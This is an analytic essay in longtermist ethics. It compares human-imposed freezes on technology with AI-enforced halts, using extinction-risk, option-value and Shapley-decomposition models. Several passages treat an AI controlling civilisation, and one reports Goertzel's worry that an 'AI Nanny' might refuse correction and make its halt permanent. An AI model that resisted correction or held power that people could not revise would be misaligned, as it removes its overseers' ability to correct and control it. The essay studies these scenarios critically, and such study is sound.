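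If the value of a century grows over time, the future is worth more, but not enough to reach Bostrom's numbers. With a constant risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's formulas value the future at 20 times the present century if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, and at 180 times if it grows with the square of time. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation that spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, the figure is about 2,400 times.

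For a comparison of halts, a constant risk works just like a discount rate. If the risk is 20% a century during a freeze as well as after it, a 100-year freeze loses 20% as much as permanent stagnation, and a 300-year freeze loses 49%. (If the freeze removed the risk while it lasted, there would be no such loss.)

The AI might also be much better than free humans at preventing catastrophes. Suppose it kept people safe on Earth for a billion years, while a free humanity would face a 20% risk every century. Stagnation would then provide ten million centuries at today's level, while a free humanity could expect only four, though better ones. Stagnation would contain more value unless an average century of freedom was worth at least 2.5 million times as much as a century today. Thorstad notes that a single AI in control of civilisation might end the danger, an idea he takes from Bostrom, but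 sets it aside as too large a subject for his paper. Because of this possibility, a pessimist about human survival can't simply assume that permanent stagnation is a disaster.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. The "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity has recently become powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to manage that power. It predicts that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk of extinction is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, Thorstad's formula gives a future worth about 640 centuries instead of four. This depends on the dangerous period being short. If it lasts fifty centuries, humanity almost certainly dies out before it ends, and the value falls back to about four.

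Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall and finds them all too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser, which Ord describes in terms of virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that even complete unity would have a limited effect. If a country with 5% of the world's people merged with all the others, the new state would have twenty times as many people to protect, so survival would be at most twenty times as important to it. That is much too small an increase to support the argument.

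Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments. But in the model consumption causes the risk, while the dangers that worry pessimists most, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its spending optimally, which it has not done so far.

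Settling other planets might also reduce the risk. It would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for all risks combined. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but building them would take millennia.

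These are good objections to anyone who is sure that the danger will pass, but *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that certainty isn't necessary. Some risks, like nuclear war, build up over time, while others come from a single transition. Superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if it doesn't, that danger may be over. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's survival for good. Even a 5% chance of lasting another billion years adds 500,000 centuries to humanity's expected future.

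Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for ten thousand years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving that long is about 18%, the average of about 37% at the lower rate and almost zero at the higher one. The longer the period, the more this average depends on the lowest rate one considers plausible.

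Thorstad replies to such arguments that a claim with little evidence doesn't deserve even a modest probability. That is a fair warning against choosing 5% arbitrarily. But someone who concludes that the future is worth only a few centuries must be almost certain that the risk will stay high forever, and the evidence for that is no better.

### How long a difference lasts

Even if humanity survives, a difference made now may not last. A permanent loss is astronomically large only if the world would otherwise have gone well for an astronomically long time, and nobody has a record of predicting successfully that far ahead. Tarsney works out how much this uncertainty matters in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*.

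Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing extinction would, on his deliberately cautious estimate, raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. To get this number, he supposes that all of humanity's labour over the thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point, and calculates the share of that labour that $1 million would buy.

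Events after the first thousand years can cancel the benefit. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money had saved. Or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity if it had died out, in which case saving humanity made less difference. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the benefit lasts t years is e^(−rt). This lowers the expected value of later benefits just as a discount rate would, although Tarsney gives every life equal weight.

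The result depends heavily on whether humanity settles space. If humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it can use grows roughly with the cube of time, and preventing extinction is the better choice if r, the rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135 a year, or one every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, r must be below about 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 80 million years. Tarsney considers the first condition plausible but far from certain, and the second extremely demanding under his cautious assumptions.

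At a rate of 0.000135, a 100-year freeze would lose about 1.3% as much as permanent stagnation, assuming the same rate applied during the freeze. Stagnation would then be about 75 times as bad, far less than fifty million times. The loss from stagnation also might not last, partly because a civilisation from another part of the universe could eventually settle the stars that humans were unable to reach.

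Tarsney does not think anyone should settle on a single rate. He assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability to humanity settling space, and a further one in a thousand to the rate being no higher than one event per million years. These two probabilities are enough to make preventing extinction about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. If he also allows small chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of digital minds, the figure rises to 160 billion.

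He is uneasy about winning the argument this way, because the advantage could depend on a chain of assumptions with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong when a decision depends on such a small probability. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism and have not agreed on how to avoid it. It also affects the astronomical waste argument, though less severely. Someone who thinks that settling the galaxies is fairly likely, and that an advanced civilisation would be very stable, doesn't need tiny probabilities to conclude that stagnation is far worse than delay.

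Tarsney leans towards caring about the future on a scale of thousands or millions of years, rather than billions or trillions. If one cancelling event happens every 100,000 years, nearly all the value of saving humanity comes within the first million years or so. At that rate, permanent stagnation would be about a thousand times as bad as a 100-year freeze.

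## How much of the gap comes from revisability alone

A human freeze is shorter than AI-enforced stagnation, and people can revise it. Most of the comparisons so far combine these two differences, so they don't show how much of the extra loss under stagnation comes from people's inability to lift it. Separating the two requires a formula that fits any halt and examples of halts that have one feature without the other.

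### The value of a halt

Let 1 stand for the value of a future in which humanity is free to develop from today. Suppose that a halt has exit probability p, lasts T years if it ends, and costs a fraction ε (the Greek letter epsilon) of the future's value for each year of delay. If it never ends, humanity keeps a fraction s of that value. The expected value of the halt is then

p(1 − εT) + (1 − p)s.

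On the total view, ε and s are both tiny. Ord's estimate of the galaxies that become unreachable gives an ε of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If ten billion people lived on Earth for as long as it stayed habitable, s would be about 10⁻¹³ of what Bostrom estimates the supercluster could hold.

Assume, purely for illustration, that a 100-year freeze has a 90% chance of ending, and that an AI-enforced stagnation has a 1% chance of breaking down after 10,000 years. The exit probabilities differ by 0.89. The values of the two halts differ by 0.890000002. In general, the gap between halt A and halt B is

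(p_A − p_B)(1 − s) − ε(p_A T_A − p_B T_B),

and when s and ε are this small, only the difference between the exit probabilities is large enough to notice. Someone who holds the total view can therefore ignore the lengths of the two halts, unless they run to millions of years, and ask which one is more likely to end.

The gap in the example is smaller under two other assumptions. If value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, the Earth's 10¹⁷ lives are worth 17/30 as much as the supercluster's 10³⁰, so s is about 0.57 and the gap shrinks from 0.89 to about 0.39. If the AI fills the stars with a civilisation a quarter as valuable as a free humanity's, the gap is about 0.64. That civilisation adds value only in the stagnation case, because a human freeze that never ended would leave the stars empty.

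Discounting is a bigger problem. At a discount rate of 1% a year, εT equals 1 for a 100-year halt, so the approximation 1 − εT implies that none of the future's value is left, when 37% actually remains. Replacing 1 − εT with e^(−εT) corrects the arithmetic, but the length of a halt then matters about as much as its chance of ending, and the simple rule about exit probabilities fails.

### Four halts

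The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes two ways an effect can be reversible. It may fade by itself once people stop sustaining it, or people may be able to undo it. A halt with an end date is reversible in the first way, and a revisable halt is reversible in the second. A halt can have both features, just one, or neither.

| Halt | Can people lift it? | Does it have an end date? | Assumed value |
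|---|---|---|---|
| Dated human freeze | yes | yes | 1 |
| Open-ended human freeze | yes | no | 0.8 |
| Timed AI halt | no | yes, after 100 years | 1 |
| AI-enforced stagnation | no | no | 0 |

The values in the last column are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The open-ended freeze gets 0.8, based on an assumed four-in-five chance that people eventually lift it. The column leaves out losses from delay, which would change only the eighth decimal place for a century-long halt.

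The timed AI halt resembles a real proposal in Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He suggested building a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with control of robots and worldwide surveillance, to hold back dangerous technology while humanity worked out how to create something much more powerful. One of the machine's built-in goals would be to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a limit Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. At Ord's rate, a 200-year delay would reduce the future's value by about four parts in a hundred million.

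This machine would be gentler than the timed AI halt in the table. It would try to abolish disease and scarcity, and would block only technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its goals. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* lists three versions of the idea, in which the delay lasts for a set time, until certain conditions hold, or permanently. In a 2011 essay, Goertzel rejects a permanent or very long constraint on new technology as undesirable. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a machine that would forestall superintelligence forever.

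If a halt is certain to end, revisability adds almost nothing on the total view. Humanity regains its freedom after a century under both the dated freeze and the timed AI halt. If people lifted the freeze early, they would avoid at most the entire loss from delay, about two parts in a hundred million.

When a halt has no end date, nearly all its value comes from people being able to revise it. The open-ended freeze is worth 0.8 and the stagnation is worth nothing. Neither would end on a set date, and the only difference between them is that people can lift the freeze.

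These results assume that end dates hold. In a human freeze, people who can bring the end date forward can usually also push it back. If there were a 5% chance that they would keep extending a dated freeze forever, the freeze would be worth 0.95, less than the timed AI halt. Revisability would then reduce the value of a halt, because people could not postpone the AI's end date.

An end date enforced by an AI might not hold either. Goertzel accepts that a machine designed to pursue fixed goals might misinterpret them, and that one built to protect its goals might refuse a correction, though he argues that it would have no reason to replace them with selfish ones. As a partial remedy, he proposes another goal, to be open-minded about the possibility of such mistakes, but he admits that the machine could misinterpret that one too. If it misread the instruction to hand over control, a timed halt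 would become permanent, and people would have no way to lift it.

Even when a freeze is certain to end, people now alive have a stronger reason to want it to be revisable, because they may die before it ends. In the simple model of life expectancy used earlier, the average person could expect to live 152 more years under a 100-year freeze and 865 more under a 20-year one. Being able to lift a 100-year freeze after 20 years could therefore add about 700 years to their average life expectancy.

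### Sharing the credit

The dated freeze is worth 1 more than the stagnation because it is revisable and has an end date. How much of that difference comes from revisability depends on which feature is added first. Adding revisability to the stagnation raises its value by 0.8, and then adding an end date raises it by another 0.2. If the end date is added first, it raises the value by the full 1 and revisability adds nothing.

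Economists often have this problem when they try to divide an outcome among several causes. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend averaging over all the possible orders. The method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on games in which players cooperate. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the two features are the players, there are only two orders, and the averages are

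revisability: (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4,

end date: (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6.

Audoly and colleagues list four properties and say that only this method has all four. The shares add up exactly to the total. The order of the causes doesn't affect the shares. A cause that never changes the outcome gets a share of zero. If the outcome is a sum of several quantities, one can split each quantity separately and add the results.

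The overlap between the two features explains where the shares come from. Let R be 1 if a halt is revisable and 0 if it isn't, and let E do the same for an end date. The assumed values then fit the equation

value = 0.8R + E − 0.8RE.

The last term is negative because the features are substitutes. One way out is enough to end a halt, so a second adds less than it would alone. The Shapley method splits such a term equally between the causes that share it, so each feature is credited with 0.4 less than it would have contributed by itself.

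Different assumptions give very different shares. The table changes the assumed values and keeps the stagnation at zero.

| Assumption | Revisability only | End date only | Both | Share for revisability | Share for end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| People rarely lift open-ended freezes | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| The AI often breaks its promise to end the halt | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.325 |
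| People rarely lift freezes and often override end dates | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.65 |

The share in the bottom row is negative because people who can lift or extend the halt mostly extend it. Revisability is then a slight disadvantage on average, even though a halt with no end date can end only if someone lifts it.

None of these splits is the true share of revisability. Averaging the two orders is a fair way to divide credit, but someone designing a halt only needs to know what a new feature would add to those already in place. On the original values, an end date adds 0.2 to a freeze that people can already lift, while a human override adds nothing to a timed AI halt. The gap between a human freeze and AI-enforced stagnation depends on the kind of freeze. If the freeze is open-ended, the gap is 0.8 and all of it comes from revisability. If it has an end date that people will certainly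 keep, the gap is 1, and the 0.4 credited to revisability is only an average of 0.8 and zero.

### Learning before an irreversible step

The four values rest on the assumption that resuming progress is equally safe at any date. If resuming might be dangerous on one date and much safer on a later one, being able to choose the date becomes valuable even when a halt is certain to end.

Economists studying decisions about land, Arrow and Fisher (1974) in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry (1974) in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden drawback when waiting would bring better information. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces the uncertain value of the forests with its average will cut them down too often, because the average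 leaves out the value of being able to decide later, when more is known.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. There are two periods, and the owner of a piece of land can preserve or develop it in each. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what each choice is worth. An owner who waits for that information gets the average of the better outcomes, whereas one who settles the second period in advance gets only the better of the average outcomes. Writing E for the average over what might turn out to be true,

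E[max(preserve, develop)] ≥ max(E[preserve], E[develop]).

The difference between the two sides is the option value of keeping the land undeveloped, which economists also call quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept. It is never negative, and Fisher notes that it doesn't depend on risk aversion.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. If a forest turns out to be valuable, perhaps because of the genes in it, preserving it for both periods is worth 320. If it doesn't, preserving it is worth 60. Keeping the forest for the first period and then turning it into farmland is worth 140 either way. If we assume for simplicity that the two outcomes are equally likely, preserving the forest whatever happens is worth 190 on average. Waiting, and then keeping the forest only if it proves valuable, is worth the average of 320 and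 140, which is 230, so being able to respond to the news adds 40.

Resuming progress after a halt is the irreversible step, since a dangerous technology may destroy the future before anyone can ban it again. But the OECD chapter points out that waiting gains nothing if nobody can learn from it. *Adding important nuances* mentions one reason to wait besides learning, which is that the action may become more beneficial later, as resuming would if safety research continued during the freeze.

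### A freeze that lapses on the wrong day

Suppose that a dated freeze is about to lapse. All the probabilities in this example are assumptions. There is a 20% chance that the world is in a bad state, in which resuming carries a 50% risk of permanent loss. Otherwise the risk is 2%. If the freeze lapses automatically, the total risk is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116, or 11.6%.

Now suppose that people can detect the bad state and extend the freeze by 200 years if they find it, and that safety research in those years cuts the risk from 50% to 5%. The total becomes

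0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

The power to extend the freeze saves 9% of the future's value. Since people use it only one time in five, the expected delay is 40 years, which costs about 8 × 10⁻⁹ of the future, or roughly one part in a hundred million. The benefit is about eleven million times the cost. (Bostrom's model of safety tests gave much smaller gains, partly because it counted only people now alive, for whom every year of waiting is expensive.)

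The example assumes that nobody could quickly impose a new freeze after the old one lapsed. That seems reasonable if laboratories in many countries would restart immediately while a new agreement took years to negotiate. If people could easily stop again, an automatic lapse would be much less dangerous, and so would the end of a timed AI halt.

Nearly all of the 9% comes from the extra time for safety research, not from being able to detect danger. Extending the freeze by 200 years without running any test would reduce the total risk to the same 2.6%. The loss from delay would then be about 4 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 8 × 10⁻⁹, so detection reduces the loss by only about three parts in a hundred million.

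Economists define option value in two ways that differ on this point. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's definition measures what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's, from their work on business investment, measures how much better off someone is choosing between acting now and later than between acting now and never. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that the two can differ, because being able to act later may be useful even to someone who learns nothing in the meantime. Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. In the example, the option value is about 0.00000003 by Arrow, Fisher and Henry's definition and 0.09 by Dixit and Pindyck's.

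Learning becomes much more important if the extra centuries are dangerous, for example if an extension has a 10% chance of ending in permanent loss, perhaps through a war or because people never lift the freeze.

| Plan | Value if waiting is safe | Value if an extension carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Let the freeze lapse | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Always extend by 200 years | 0.974 | 0.877 |
| Extend only if a test finds the bad state | 0.974 | 0.955 |

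With the 10% risk, always extending the freeze is slightly worse than letting it lapse, so people who couldn't tell the good state from the bad one should resume progress on schedule. A reliable test raises the value by 0.071, and Traeger's two definitions now give the same number.

The danger of waiting also determines when people should stop extending the freeze. Suppose that after the extra 200 years they could cut the remaining risk from 5% to 0.5% by waiting another 200. On the total view, the delay itself would give them practically no reason to refuse, and they should wait unless the new extension carried more than about a 4.5% risk of permanent loss. The same reasoning would apply at the next deadline. A society could calculate correctly every time and still extend its freeze for thousands of years, as long as it kept finding a little more risk to remove and judging the wait safe.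 If it was too optimistic about the safety of waiting, being able to revise the freeze would have made permanent loss more likely.

Environmental economists know a version of this problem. Damage to nature may be irreversible, which favours restraint, but restraint can also be hard to undo. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims mentions sunk costs and political inflexibility as reasons to adopt less protective policies, and says their effect is often larger than that of irreversible damage. In a freeze, political inflexibility would do most of its harm after the danger had passed, when people had good reason to resume but couldn't agree to.

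The law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), describes a principle that covers both kinds of mistake: paying a premium to freeze the status quo and keep one's flexibility while new information comes in. A human freeze fits this description if people can lift it, and the premium is very low on the total view. AI-enforced stagnation also freezes the status quo, but it leaves people no flexibility, so they can't use anything they learn about the risks of progress.

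A human override is also worth having in a timed AI halt, because it lets people choose a good moment to resume. If the AI releases people on a date when resuming carries the risks in the example, its halt is worth 0.884. A freeze with an end date that people can extend is worth 0.974, assuming that waiting is safe. If the open-ended freeze has a four-in-five chance of ending and the same prospects once it does, it is worth about 0.78. The Shapley shares become 0.43 for revisability and 0.54 for the end date, close to the original 0.4 and 0.6. But revisability now adds 0.09 to a halt that would have ended anyway, whereas before it added nothing.

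### Whether the power to choose matters in itself

So far, revisability has counted only for what people achieve with it. To see whether it has any further value, suppose that the dated freeze and the timed AI halt end on the same day with the same consequences, and that daily life is equally good under both. The people living under the freeze never use their power to change the date, and everyone knows in advance that they won't. Anyone who still prefers the freeze must value that power for its own sake.

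Many people would prefer it. Republican political philosophers hold that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could at any time. By that standard, people under the AI are unfree however gently it treats them, and a reliable release date only limits how long they are unfree.

One reason to distrust this preference is that the power to change an arrangement is nearly always useful in ordinary life. Rulers make mistakes, and promises about the next century are seldom reliable. Someone asked to imagine an AI that will certainly keep its word may still doubt it, and mistake that doubt for a belief that choosing is good in itself. This may explain part of the preference, but honesty and friendship are usually useful too, and few people conclude that they are good only because they are useful.

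It is also unclear who could lift the freeze. A woman born in its second century never agreed to it and has one vote among billions. If most people want to keep the freeze, she can't resume research, just as she couldn't under the AI. But she can still argue and campaign, and she belongs to the group that decides, which may be what people value. If only a small council could lift the freeze, most people would have little more say than they would under the AI.

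Goertzel's proposal, in which a machine would enforce the halt, falls between a temporary halt and a permanent one. Part of him rebels against the idea, but he compares the machine to government, which he also considers offensive and necessary. The machine would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. If such a majority turned against the halt, the machine might have to stop enforcing it, so people would have at least some power to revise it.

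In AI-enforced stagnation the AI imposes the halt, but people would have built the AI. A generation that does this resembles a man who hands over his car keys before he starts drinking, and one could see its decision as self-government. The comparison gets weaker with time. After 200 years, unless the AI had abolished death, nobody who had agreed to the arrangement would be alive, and everyone living would be bound by their ancestors' choice.

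If self-government is a good that people enjoy year by year, it hardly affects the comparison on the total view. If losing it removed a tenth of the value of life for ten billion people during a 100-year halt, the loss would equal a billion century-long lives, out of the 10³⁰ that the supercluster could hold over a billion years. Even the loss from delay is trillions of times larger. Losing self-government matters more if one counts only people now alive. On average, they would live through about 37 years of the halt and lose the equivalent of nearly four years of life.

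The value might instead belong to the future as a whole, so that a civilisation that had always directed its own history would be worth, say, 1% more than an otherwise identical one that had spent a century under a guardian. Then the loss from the guardian's century would be 500,000 times the loss from the delay. But it is hard to explain why people living freely around a distant star, a million years after the AI gave up control, would have less valuable lives because of that century.

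With the assumed values, the open-ended freeze has a 20% chance of never ending, whereas the timed AI halt is certain to end after a century. Anyone who holds the total view and chooses the freeze for the sake of self-government is therefore giving up a fifth of the future's expected value, or 2 × 10²⁹ lives. Few people who hold that view would care enough about self-government to accept that loss.

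Someone who regards self-government as a right may refuse to quantify its value, relying on a kind of moral claim that Ord's method deliberately leaves out. Suppose every generation was free to lift the freeze but chose to keep it, until the Earth became uninhabitable. On the total view this would be almost as bad as AI-enforced stagnation, but on the rights-based view it would wrong nobody, because the people living under the freeze could have ended it.

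## How likely each halt is to end, and what happens meanwhile

On the total view, comparing two halts mostly means comparing how likely each is to end, and so far those probabilities have been assumptions. Nobody can measure them, because there has never been a worldwide halt to technological progress. But we can work out what they depend on, and there is evidence about some of those factors.

### Three competing chances

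In each year of a human freeze, there is a chance x that people lift it (exit), a chance λ (lambda) that they lose the power or the will ever to lift it (entrenchment), and a chance μ (mu) that a catastrophe wipes out humanity or leaves the survivors unable to rebuild (the background risk). Entrenchment might happen through repeated postponement or rigid amendment rules, for instance. If none of the three happens, the freeze goes on for another year.

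When these chances are small and stay the same every year, the exit probability is simply exit's share of the total:

p = x / (x + λ + μ).

The average time until one of the three happens is 1 / (x + λ + μ) years.

If x is 1% and λ and μ are 0.1% each, for example, then p is 0.01 / 0.012, or 83%, and the freeze lasts 83 years on average. The other 17% is split equally between entrenchment and catastrophe. At Ord's rate, a delay of 83 years loses about 1.7 parts in a hundred million of the future's value, so the expected loss from never getting out is about ten million times the loss from the delay. Changing x hardly affects this ratio, because a slower exit increases both losses by about the same proportion.

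| Exit, x | Entrenchment, λ | Catastrophe, μ | Exit probability, p | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 90% | 90 years |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 83% | 83 years |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 48% | 48 years |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 48% | 48 years |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 33% | 33 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 33% | 333 years |

The last two rows have the same exit probability, although one halt lasts ten times as long as the other. A halt can be short because people lift it or because a disaster ends it, so its length alone is a poor guide to how it will end.

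The formula describes an open-ended freeze. If people set an end date and keep to it, x is zero until that date, and the chance that a freeze of T years reaches its end without entrenchment or catastrophe is e^(−(λ + μ)T). With the same 0.1% a year for each danger, that chance is 82% for a century, 55% for three centuries and 14% for a thousand years.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of lifting the freeze is also a simplification. Suppose the chance starts at 1% but halves every 20 years, as fewer people remember what progress was like. Then, even if nothing else can go wrong, the chance that people ever lift the freeze is only about 25%, whereas with a constant 1% they would be certain to lift it eventually.

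### The danger of standing still

The best evidence about background risk concerns natural disasters. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were one in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes that the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below one in 87,000 too, since a species facing that risk would have a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which suggests a yearly risk below one in 870,000.

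A species that had died out could not be doing this calculation, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much a long record of survival proves. They assumed that the ability to do science appears by chance at some point in a species's history. If extinction were very frequent, the few survivors doing science would be those that developed it early, and they would look back on a short past, whereas humans look back on a long one. In this model, correcting for the selection effect changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The record would be worthless only if science took a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to appear, which they find implausible.

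If natural disasters have a one in 87,000 chance of ending humanity each year, they have about a 0.1% chance of doing so during a 100-year freeze. If they were the only background risk, p in the first example would rise from 83% to 91%. They matter much more to a permanent halt. Even at a tenth of that rate, one in 870,000 a year, humanity would have about a 32% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. An AI that keeps ten billion people alive for as long as the Earth stays habitable may therefore need to reduce the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes far below its natural level.

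We can learn almost nothing about human-made dangers from the same method, because they are too new. Surviving eighty years with nuclear weapons only makes a yearly extinction risk above about 3% unlikely. Any finer estimate has to rely on judgment. Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks this century works out at about 0.18% a year, but more than half of that comes from AI, which a freeze would hold back. He puts engineered pandemics at about one in 30, or 0.03% a year, and nuclear war at about one in 1,000, or 0.001% a year. With x and λ unchanged, p is 78% if μ equals Ord's whole estimate and 91% if it includes only nuclear war.

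Several economists and philosophers think stagnation is dangerous even if the yearly risk is modest. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) first suppose that the risk depends only on the level of technology. A world that stops at a dangerous level runs the same risk every year, so its chance of survival shrinks towards zero. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer than it is today, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and if the century were repeated enough times, a catastrophe would presumably become inevitable. William MacAskill likewise warns that a stagnant society would be less able to respond to existing dangers. A world that had stopped at 1920s technology would have gone on burning coal and oil with no good replacement.

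A temporary freeze prolongs the time spent at the dangerous level, but not forever. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 100-year freeze lowers humanity's chance of survival by 9.5% of what it would otherwise have been, and a 300-year freeze lowers it by 26%. The 9.5% loss is nearly five million times the share of galaxies lost to a century's delay. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run and currently faces a risk of 0.1% a year. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year freeze would lower it by almost as much.

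Richer societies tend to spend more on safety, which strengthens the argument. This produces an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk rises at first and later falls. A freeze would hold people at the stage where they can destroy themselves but will not yet spend much to avoid it. In the model, people also take more care to protect the future if they expect it to be better. Those who knew their freeze would end would therefore have a reason for caution that those who had given up on progress would lack. In Aschenbrenner's original version of the model, even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future.

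The argument depends on safety and technology advancing together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety policies and tools improve over time, whatever happens to the rest of technology. Humanity can then survive if technology grows slowly but is doomed if it grows too fast, so a freeze would do very well. Some real protections work this way, since governments can dismantle warheads, store food and make better use of existing vaccines without inventing anything. But new vaccines and better ways of detecting diseases need research, which a freeze on all technology would also stop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a more selective course, and suggests that if transformative AI may be close, several years of favouring safer technologies over dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

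Bostrom expects background risk to grow without superintelligence, because other powerful technologies will emerge. That counts against a long pause on AI alone, but a general freeze would hold back those technologies too. Existing knowledge would still spread, so μ could rise without any new inventions. For example, a few thousand people might be able to make a dangerous virus today, and a few million might be able to fifty years into the freeze.

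Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that stopping permanently is the safest course if the danger comes from discovering technologies rather than from having them. In the version they call "Russian roulette", each new technology carries its own chance of disaster when people introduce it. A temporary freeze only delays these risks, unless people use the time to make the next steps safer. Permanent stagnation avoids the remaining risks but also gives up everything the new technologies would have made possible.

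Both kinds of danger are surely real. The claim that catastrophe becomes inevitable is convincing for a halt that never ends, provided nobody drives the yearly risk down. For a century-long freeze, the same reasoning establishes only that there is some risk of catastrophe. At the yearly risks that seem plausible for existing weapons alone, the total over the century may be well under 9.5%.

Human extinction may also turn out to be a temporary halt. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together these guesses give roughly a 75% chance that somebody would use the nearby stars, though perhaps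 not well. An entrenched human freeze on technology might only postpone this, since the people living under it would probably die out eventually. But an AI that kept humans safe on Earth for a billion years could stop any other species from taking their place.

### When waiting should end

If a freeze makes the next technology safer but waiting is itself dangerous, there is a best time to stop. Bostrom credits a minimal model of this problem to Binder (2021), who applied it to launching a superintelligence that would, if all went well, end the background risk. Let q(t) be the chance that resuming after t years causes a permanent loss. The chance that everything goes well is then

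e^(−μt) × (1 − q(t)).

Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the proportion μ and, if safety research is working, raises the second. People should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing by a larger proportion each year than μ, and stop when the two are equal. If q falls at a constant rate r, they should stop when it reaches

q = μ / (μ + r).

This closely resembles Bostrom's rule for people now alive, but uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of a person's yearly risk of death. In his example, the risk from launching started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, and people alive today did best to launch after 9.4 years, when the risk was 19%. If only humanity's survival is at stake and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the same decline in launch risk justifies waiting 38 years, until that risk is 0.9%.

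On the total view, entrenchment ruins the future much as extinction does, so the formula should include λ as well as μ. The table again starts from a 50% risk.

| Yearly risk of waiting, λ + μ | Best wait if the launch risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if it falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 31 years, launching at 1.9% | 110 years, launching at 17% |
| 0.1% | 38 years, launching at 0.9% | 170 years, launching at 9% |
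| One in 870,000 | 102 years, launching at 0.001% | 834 years, launching at 0.01% |

A freeze lasting several centuries makes sense here only if research is slow and the wait is extremely safe. Waiting forever is never the best choice while some background risk remains. A constant yearly risk is certain to destroy humanity in the end, so even a very dangerous launch eventually becomes the better option.

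Proposals for a halt tend to set the exit condition differently. The moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, would last until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk. Under Binder's rule, the confidence required depends on how much is lost by waiting. With slow research and a 0.2% yearly risk, people who held out for a launch risk below 1% would wait 389 years instead of 110, and would have less than an even chance of lasting that long.

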